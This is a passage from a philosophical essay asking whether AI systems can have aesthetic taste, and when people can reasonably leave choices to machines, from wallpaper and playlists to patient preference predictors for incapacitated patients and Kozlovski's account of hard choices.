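A system that analyses a picture of the wallpaper is more like Kate, a character in Nguyen's *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement*. Kate thinks carefully about every film she sees, but she also judges films she hasn't seen, calling *Justice League* boring because earlier films in the same line were. Nguyen would not accept that claim from her, because she has no first-hand experience of the film. The system also infers from past cases. Unlike Kate, it has data from the object itself, but it may never have experienced anything. Kate could get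 the experience she lacks by watching the film, but a sharper picture would not give the system that kind of experience.

Testimony about art has another weakness. If Mara's colleagues have usually agreed with her, this shows that they share her taste, but not that their taste is good. This should worry someone who wants to know what is truly beautiful, but not Ines, who is choosing wallpaper and only needs an adviser who shares her taste.

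### Taste without feeling

In 1965 Sibley wrote that to suppose people can make aesthetic judgements without aesthetic perception "is to misunderstand aesthetic judgment". Some philosophers think he was only stipulating how he would use the term "aesthetic judgment". Sibley also described a man without taste who applies words such as "delicate" by rule. Either way, this man does not exercise taste even when he is right, because he has not seen the delicacy.

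A trained neural network is a harder case because nobody gives it rules for using the word. It might detect the one clumsy line in a delicate pattern before Ines does. If taste is an ability to notice things, as Sibley thought, the network seems to have part of it. But a chemical test could have detected the iron in Hume's barrel of wine, and we wouldn't say the test had a fine palate, so detecting something may not be the same as perceiving it.

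*The Algorithmic Eye*, an essay posted online, proposes that language models may be the closest thing yet to Hume's true judges. It argues that the models have practice and can make comparisons because they have learned from more texts than anyone could read, and that they have delicacy because they can detect subtle patterns of diction and rhythm. It also argues that they are free from prejudice in Hume's sense because they have no personal history or attachment to particular authors. The essay concedes that the models do not feel, and that they mirror human judgement without originating it.

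This case is strongest for literature, where the text is the work. A model that has read a thousand descriptions of a wallpaper has not had the practice that Hume meant, because it has never looked at the wallpaper. A model with no personal attachments can also still be prejudiced, as with the image predictor that gave a high score to only one of 762 works by Picasso.

Hume's standard is also the joint verdict of a few good judges, while a language model learns from almost anyone who has written about art. Developers could train a model only on what good judges have written, if they could identify those judges. But if ten such judges praise a pattern and the model has learned from their reviews, its praise is not an independent eleventh verdict. The model's prediction could be good evidence of what the judges would say about a pattern that none of them has seen.

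### Machines and flair

Making beautiful things seems to require some ability to judge them, so a machine that creates might also judge. The philosopher Berys Gaut argues that creating requires an original and valuable result and what he calls flair. Helliwell (2026), in *Can AI Create with flair?*, finds four conditions in Gaut's account. The maker must act with a relevant purpose rather than succeed by pure luck, have some understanding or skill, use judgement in applying any rules, and be able to evaluate the work. The last condition excludes chimpanzees that keep adding paint until a trainer takes the picture away.

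Gaut denied that computers could meet the second condition, relying on the philosopher John Searle's argument that running a program is not enough for understanding. Helliwell replies that skill may be enough and does not require understanding, since a great athlete may be unable to explain the sport well enough to coach it. She thinks that if this is right, a machine could meet all four conditions.

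Her example of evaluation is a generative adversarial network, which consists of two neural networks. One generates images, and the other, called the discriminator, scores how likely each image is to come from the set of pictures used in training. The first network then adjusts its weights to raise its scores, so its images look more and more like the training pictures.

This may be enough to satisfy Gaut's condition, but the discriminator's score measures resemblance to the training pictures, not beauty. If those pictures were two hundred ugly wallpapers, convincing ugly wallpapers would score highest. The system evaluates its own work, but by a standard its developers set when they chose the pictures.

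Thomson-Jones (2026), in *Rule-Bound Creativity and the Art of Artificial Intelligence*, denies that generative AI is creative. She accepts that following rules can be creative, but only if an agent is following them, and she argues that the rules of generative AI only model some functions of agency. Helliwell agrees that such systems lack full agency, but she doesn't think that flair requires it.

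### Goals that a system sets for itself

A machine's standards might more plausibly count as its own if it chose them. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) describes how an agent could choose its own goals. In the simplest version, the agent picks a goal state, receives a reward of 1 whenever it is in that state and 0 otherwise, and learns how to reach it. The agent picks its goals using a higher-order objective, which Gershman calls a subjective function because it depends on the agent's own internal state. The term does not imply that the agent has feelings.

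His main example is a function that favours goals that will turn out better than the agent expects:

U = V − V̂

Here V is the total reward that pursuing the goal would bring, with later rewards counting for less, and V̂ is the agent's current estimate of that total. Suppose a system that designs wallpaper correctly estimates that stripes are worth 8, but estimates that ferns are worth 2 when they would bring 6. Stripes score V − V̂ = 8 − 8 = 0 and ferns score 6 − 2 = 4, so it should work on ferns. As it learns, its estimate for ferns rises to 6, their score falls to 0, and it moves on to something else. V isn't known in advance, so the system also has to learn to predict which goals will bring more reward than it estimates. Gershman says that the framework is not yet a fully worked-out practical algorithm.

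Such a system would seem to develop interests and then tire of them. But Gershman points out that the two levels can always be treated as one ordinary learning problem if the agent's internal state counts as part of its environment. The rule for choosing goals is then part of a fixed objective that a programmer wrote. This doesn't prove that the system's values are not its own, since nobody chooses their first likes and dislikes. Ines's dislike of ochre is still hers even if it came from her genes or her upbringing.

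Sparks's *Machines and Moral Judgment* suggests a stricter test, though it concerns morality, not taste. Someone who makes moral judgements can step back from any of their own motives and ask "yes, but would it be good?". Sparks argues that an agent with a specified reward cannot step back like this from the goal of maximising it. Gershman's agent can drop ferns, but it cannot evaluate whether beating its own estimates is worth doing. By Sparks's test, it would set its own goals without having values that it endorses.

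The test seems too strict for simple pleasures. Ines can enjoy a hot bath without asking whether she ought to. The bath is pleasant to her because it feels good, and U = V − V̂ doesn't show whether anything feels good to the machine.

### What depends on whether machines have experiences

Nobody has settled whether machines have experiences or ever could. For many purposes the answer makes no difference. A system's predictions about Ines, for example, would be right equally often either way. But the answer does affect whether the system can appreciate a pattern, and so whether it can judge beauty in the sense that Wollheim's principle makes most plausible. A language model's statement that it finds a pattern beautiful is weak evidence of experience, because the model has learned from many texts in which people say such things.

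Even if a machine enjoyed wallpaper, its enjoyment would guide Ines no better than Tom's, because on Lasersohn's account it would just be one more judge. A system that feels nothing but predicts her responses well would serve her better than one that loves stripes and assumes she will too. Someone who follows Hume's standard might be more interested in the second system's opinion, if it had the qualities of a good judge.

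### Working it out for oneself

In Nguyen's view, Ines could reasonably keep choosing for herself even if a system could predict her taste better than she can. He compares appreciating art to playing a game in which people try to win but mainly value the playing. He and his spouse both try to win at board games, but they avoid reading strategy guides on their own because the games would be less fun if one of them became much better. Similarly, people try to judge a painting correctly, but they mostly value the looking, interpreting and arguing involved. Accepting an expert's verdict skips that activity, just as looking up the answer to a puzzle skips the solving.

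Nguyen illustrates this with a museum visitor called Brandon. Brandon looks only at the paintings and details that his audio guide mentions, and he accepts its verdict once he can see the qualities it describes. He therefore satisfies the acquaintance principle, and his opinions may all be correct. Nguyen still thinks Brandon's aesthetic life is poorer than Kate's, because Brandon never decides for himself what to look at or what to make of it.

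People don't demand this kind of independence everywhere. A patient who takes the pills her doctor prescribes needs good reasons to trust the doctor, but she doesn't need to understand the chemistry. According to Nguyen, this is because in medicine the right answer matters more than the process of finding it. In *Art as a Shelter from Science*, Nguyen (2023) adds that people avoid second-hand aesthetic judgements because they have adopted social norms against them, not because such judgements are unusable.

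*Autonomy and aesthetic valuing* objects that this account misconstrues the value of aesthetic belief. Optimists about testimony also point out that people can accept a verdict and still engage with the work. A friend's recommendation may be why someone looks at a painting at all.

If a machine picks the songs for Ines's playlist, she still listens to them and can decide for herself whether they are any good. She loses something only if she enjoys hunting for music, or if she becomes like Brandon and never explores beyond what the machine plays. She can avoid becoming like Brandon by choosing an album herself now and then.

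With a house, the result matters more. Ines may enjoy viewing old cottages, but an enjoyable search wouldn't console her if the one she bought turned out to be damp. She could reasonably let a machine check prices, surveys and travel times for a thousand houses and show her the best five. Her own judgement is most useful at the viewings, where she can find out how a house feels to walk around. The process that Nguyen values may also continue for years after Ines moves in, as she decides what to do with each room.

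A dating service might predict accurately that Ines and a man called Rafael would be happy together, and she might be glad of the introduction. But if she married him only because he had the highest score, he could reasonably complain that she had not chosen him. Nguyen's comparison with games does not explain this complaint, since Rafael cares about the outcome of her search and not about how absorbing it was. He wants her to commit to him, and no machine can do that for her. She can still delegate the search, as people already do in some families that arrange introductions and leave the couple free to refuse.

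### Predicting what a patient would want

Sometimes the person whose preferences matter can no longer choose. Suppose Ines is unconscious after a stroke and her doctors need to know whether to keep her on a ventilator. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that most people leave no written instructions for such situations, and that existing instructions often don't cover the decision needed. A surrogate, such as her sister, usually has to decide. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* points out that often no option is medically superior, so the choice depends on how the patient would weigh the risks and outcomes.

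In many countries, surrogates are supposed to follow the standard of substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a factual question, what the patient would have chosen if she could, and a moral claim, that the right decision is the one she would have chosen.

Surrogates are not very good at the factual question of what a patient would want. A 2006 systematic review by David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler found that they were right in 68% of cases. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes surrogates as no more reliable than chance, which seems too harsh if "chance" means a coin toss. A better comparison is always predicting the most common choice. If 75% of patients would refuse a certain treatment, always predicting refusal would be right 75% of the time. Many surrogates also find the responsibility very stressful.

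*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes the Patient Preference Predictor that Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed in 2014. Researchers would ask many people about their age, religion, education, health, attitudes and experiences, and about which treatments they would want in various imagined situations. A statistical model would then compare an incapacitated patient with these people and estimate the probability that she would want a given treatment. Rid and Wendler thought that, for an average person, the predictor could be at least as accurate as a surrogate.

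*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that AI may be more reliable overall than surrogates, but adds that research has not yet shown how the two compare. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* reports that predictors used in advertising are sometimes more than 95% accurate. That figure is weak evidence of how well predictors would work in medicine, because advertisers soon learn whether someone bought a product, but nobody can ask an unconscious patient whether a prediction was right. Researchers have to test predictors on people who can still answer, often about situations those people have only imagined.

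Predictions based on a patient's past wishes are also limited because those wishes can change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' end-of-life wishes stayed stable, but about 30% changed unpredictably. If 30% of patients switched between accepting and refusing a treatment, even a perfect record of their earlier wishes would match only 70% of their later ones.

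Accuracy also treats both kinds of mistake as equal. Let p be the probability that Ines would want the ventilator, and suppose that withholding it when she would want it is k times as bad as using it when she would not. Doctors should then use it whenever

p > 1/(1 + k)

If k is 4, the threshold is 20%, so they should use the ventilator even if there is a 70% chance that Ines would refuse it. But someone who fears years of dependence more than death might set k at 0.5, which raises the threshold to 67%. Even if a model predicted p perfectly, the decision would still depend on the patient's own value of k.

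The dispute over autonomy is partly about the kind of evidence a predictor uses. If it relies on Ines's age, religion and education, it treats her as a typical member of a group, when she may have had reasons to reject what most people like her want. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised predictor, a language model trained on material such as a patient's writings and medical records. That would include some of Ines's reasons, but also some very private material that she may not have wanted used this way.

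Even a personalised model only imitates Ines's reasoning and does not exercise her autonomy, but the same is true of her sister. Ines can't decide for herself, so any substituted judgement depends on a prediction. A better objection is to the moral claim in substituted judgement, since Ines might have wanted her sister to decide, even knowing that her sister could get it wrong. Following a more accurate model would then give Ines the treatment she would have chosen but take the decision away from the person she trusted with it.

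### When delegation is acceptable

*Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* (Kozlovski, 2023) argues that whether to leave a decision to AI depends on whether it is a hard choice in Chang's sense, between options on a par. Kozlovski rejects the common answer that people should delegate small decisions and keep important ones, because they already let AI systems trade stocks, assess loans and drive cars. He also rejects the idea that personal decisions are different. If there is a correct answer about which job is ideal for someone, he says, it would be absurd to ignore it just because the decision is personal.

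The first test is right that stakes matter, but they can count for or against delegating. Suppose Ines picks well 90% of the time and a machine picks well 80% of the time. Delegating then adds, on average, a tenth of the harm that a bad pick does. If a bad playlist wastes thirty minutes, the average loss is three minutes, which is less than the time she would spend making one. If a bad house costs her £50,000, the average loss is £5,000, and she should probably keep looking herself. But if the machine were more accurate than Ines, higher stakes would be a reason to delegate.

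How easily a choice can be reversed matters, as well as how much is at stake. Ines can skip a song or return a roll of wallpaper, which also gives the machine information about its mistake. If a machine wrongly chooses to remove a patient's ventilator, the patient may die and be unable to correct it. Some choices are also harder to reverse than they look, because living with them may change the person. If a year with the app has taught Ines to love grey, she may no longer want to repaint, even though she can.

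Kozlovski's own test is persuasive when a choice shapes someone's life. He says that people facing ordinary decisions are like detectives looking for the right answer, but that in hard choices they are more like authors. Someone who lets an algorithm choose between music and accountancy gives up a chance to decide what kind of person to be. This argument, like Chang's comparison with parents who choose their child's career, is much weaker when applied to a choice of wallpaper.

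She could also give the machine a rule, such as to prefer the house nearer her sister whenever two houses are on a par. The machine would then settle hard choices, but it would do so by carrying out a commitment she had made.

Being more accurate does not give an adviser the right to decide, as Moor's distinction between ability and power implies, so the machine also needs consent. Ines can let it choose her music, but it needs Tom's permission as well to choose a house that they will share, and it would need Rafael's as well to decide on a marriage. Ines should know what the machine is optimising and be able to withdraw her consent easily.

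An unconscious patient cannot give or withdraw consent, or make a hard choice herself. Doctors could ask people while they are well whether they would want such choices made by a relative, a model, or a relative who has seen the model's prediction. They could also ask which mistake each person would consider worse.
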